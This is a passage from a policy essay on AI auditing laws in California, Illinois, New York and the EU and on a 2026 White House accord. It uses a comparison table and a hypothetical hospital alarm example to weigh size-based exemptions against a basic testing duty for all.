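California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. The text of SB 813 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, but states that no developer or user of AI has to hire one. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer the audits the law covers, and they cannot audit a company if they have an interest that would compromise their independence.

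These laws could make voluntary audits more useful. A small hospital that wants an audit but can't judge the auditors could start with those California has approved. SB 813 also offers a modest incentive for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that an auditor had checked the system against a recognised standard, though this doesn't settle the case.

Companies that expect to pass an audit are the most likely to volunteer for one, just as healthier employees were more likely to join the University of Illinois wellness programme. MLex (2026) reports that Justine Gluck, a policy analyst, sees the California laws as a first step towards audit requirements. If she is right, the laws' main value may be to ensure that competent auditors exist when more states make audits compulsory.

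The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on outside checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and President Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

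Five of the accord's six signatories are in the Future of Life Institute's Index, and they are the only companies in it that had already published a safety framework. The four that had not, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, did not sign. The accord may improve its signatories' practices, but it does nothing about the companies furthest behind.

### A small dangerous firm and a large harmless one

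A good rule should cover a small firm whose AI is dangerous and exempt a large one whose AI is harmless. The next table applies the three approaches to two small firms and a large one.

| | Recruitment agency with 12 staff that filters applicants | Start-up whose biology model could help someone make a weapon | Supermarket chain that forecasts bread sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois and New York | No duties under these laws | None below the computing limit, only basic ones above it | No duties |
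| EU AI Act, once its delayed duties begin | Some duties, and more for its supplier | Depends on how general and capable the model is | Almost none |
| California's auditing laws and the accord | No duty to test | No duty to test | No duty to test |

All three approaches exempt the supermarket. Its revenue is far above $500 million, so Illinois and New York exempt it only because it falls below their computing limit. Both states would be stricter with a large games company that trained an enormous general-purpose model just to write dialogue for its characters, and Illinois would require an annual audit. The audit may be less wasteful than it looks, because a thief who stole the model could use it for other purposes.

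Small firms are the main difficulty. Only the EU's approach covers the agency, and the start-up could fall outside all three. Even if the start-up exceeded the computing limit, Illinois would not require it to have an audit, and the law's fines for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may therefore be needed.

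Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can pay for an audit, but a poor guide to how dangerous its system is. The danger depends on what the system does, how often it fails and whether the people affected can protect themselves. For example, a company with no revenue can release an open model that spreads around the world within days.

Size is a somewhat better guide for hospitals, because larger ones have more patients. In the two-hospital example, testing both alarms could prevent 260 misses a year, and a law that covered only A would prevent 200 of them, or 77%. The other 60 would all be at B, where each patient was already in more danger. A size limit can therefore prevent most of the avoidable misses without helping the worst-off patients.

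### A core duty for everyone

Lawmakers can make some safety practices compulsory without requiring all of them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI, and the next level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. The recommended level depends on how advanced a developer's AI is, so a small company with a leading model would have to meet the higher standard.

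Hospitals could have a similar arrangement. Suppose a basic check of B's alarm against existing records costs $20,000 and leads to changes that avoid 30 misses a year, half as many as a full evaluation would. These figures are invented, but a first look at a neglected system may well find the biggest problems. The basic check costs about $670 for each miss avoided. The rest of the full evaluation costs another $180,000, or $6,000 for each additional miss avoided. A law could reasonably make every hospital do the basic check, and require the full evaluation only if the hospital can afford it or the state pays.

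The obvious objection is that B's patients would still be less protected than they could be. B would miss 90 per 1,000 after the basic check, compared with 60 after a full evaluation, and its patients did nothing to deserve the difference.

How serious this is depends on what the law excuses. Patients lose little or nothing if B files a two-page form instead of a fifty-page one, but they lose more if it skips part of the test. Skipping part of the test is harder to defend when people cannot avoid the organisation. Someone who distrusts a small design studio's AI can hire another studio, but a patient in an ambulance has no such choice. If B's nurses alone would miss 100 per 1,000, an alarm that misses 90 is better than none, which might be enough on a modest version of the sufficiency view. B should still have to tell patients that it has done only the basic check.

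Excusing the start-up with the biology model is much harder to justify. The people in danger could live anywhere, and they cannot avoid the company. Holding the model back until someone has tested it might delay some useful research, whereas switching off B's alarm would take away a service that patients already rely on. The start-up should therefore have to test the model before release, even if it needs public money to do so.

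A duty can also come too early. Illinois's first compulsory audits could take place a year before California's register of auditors opens, and Brundage and colleagues already see a need for many more auditors. A government should have a free shared service running before it makes evaluation compulsory for hospitals. If the duty came first, B might have to choose between paying a fine and switching off its alarm.
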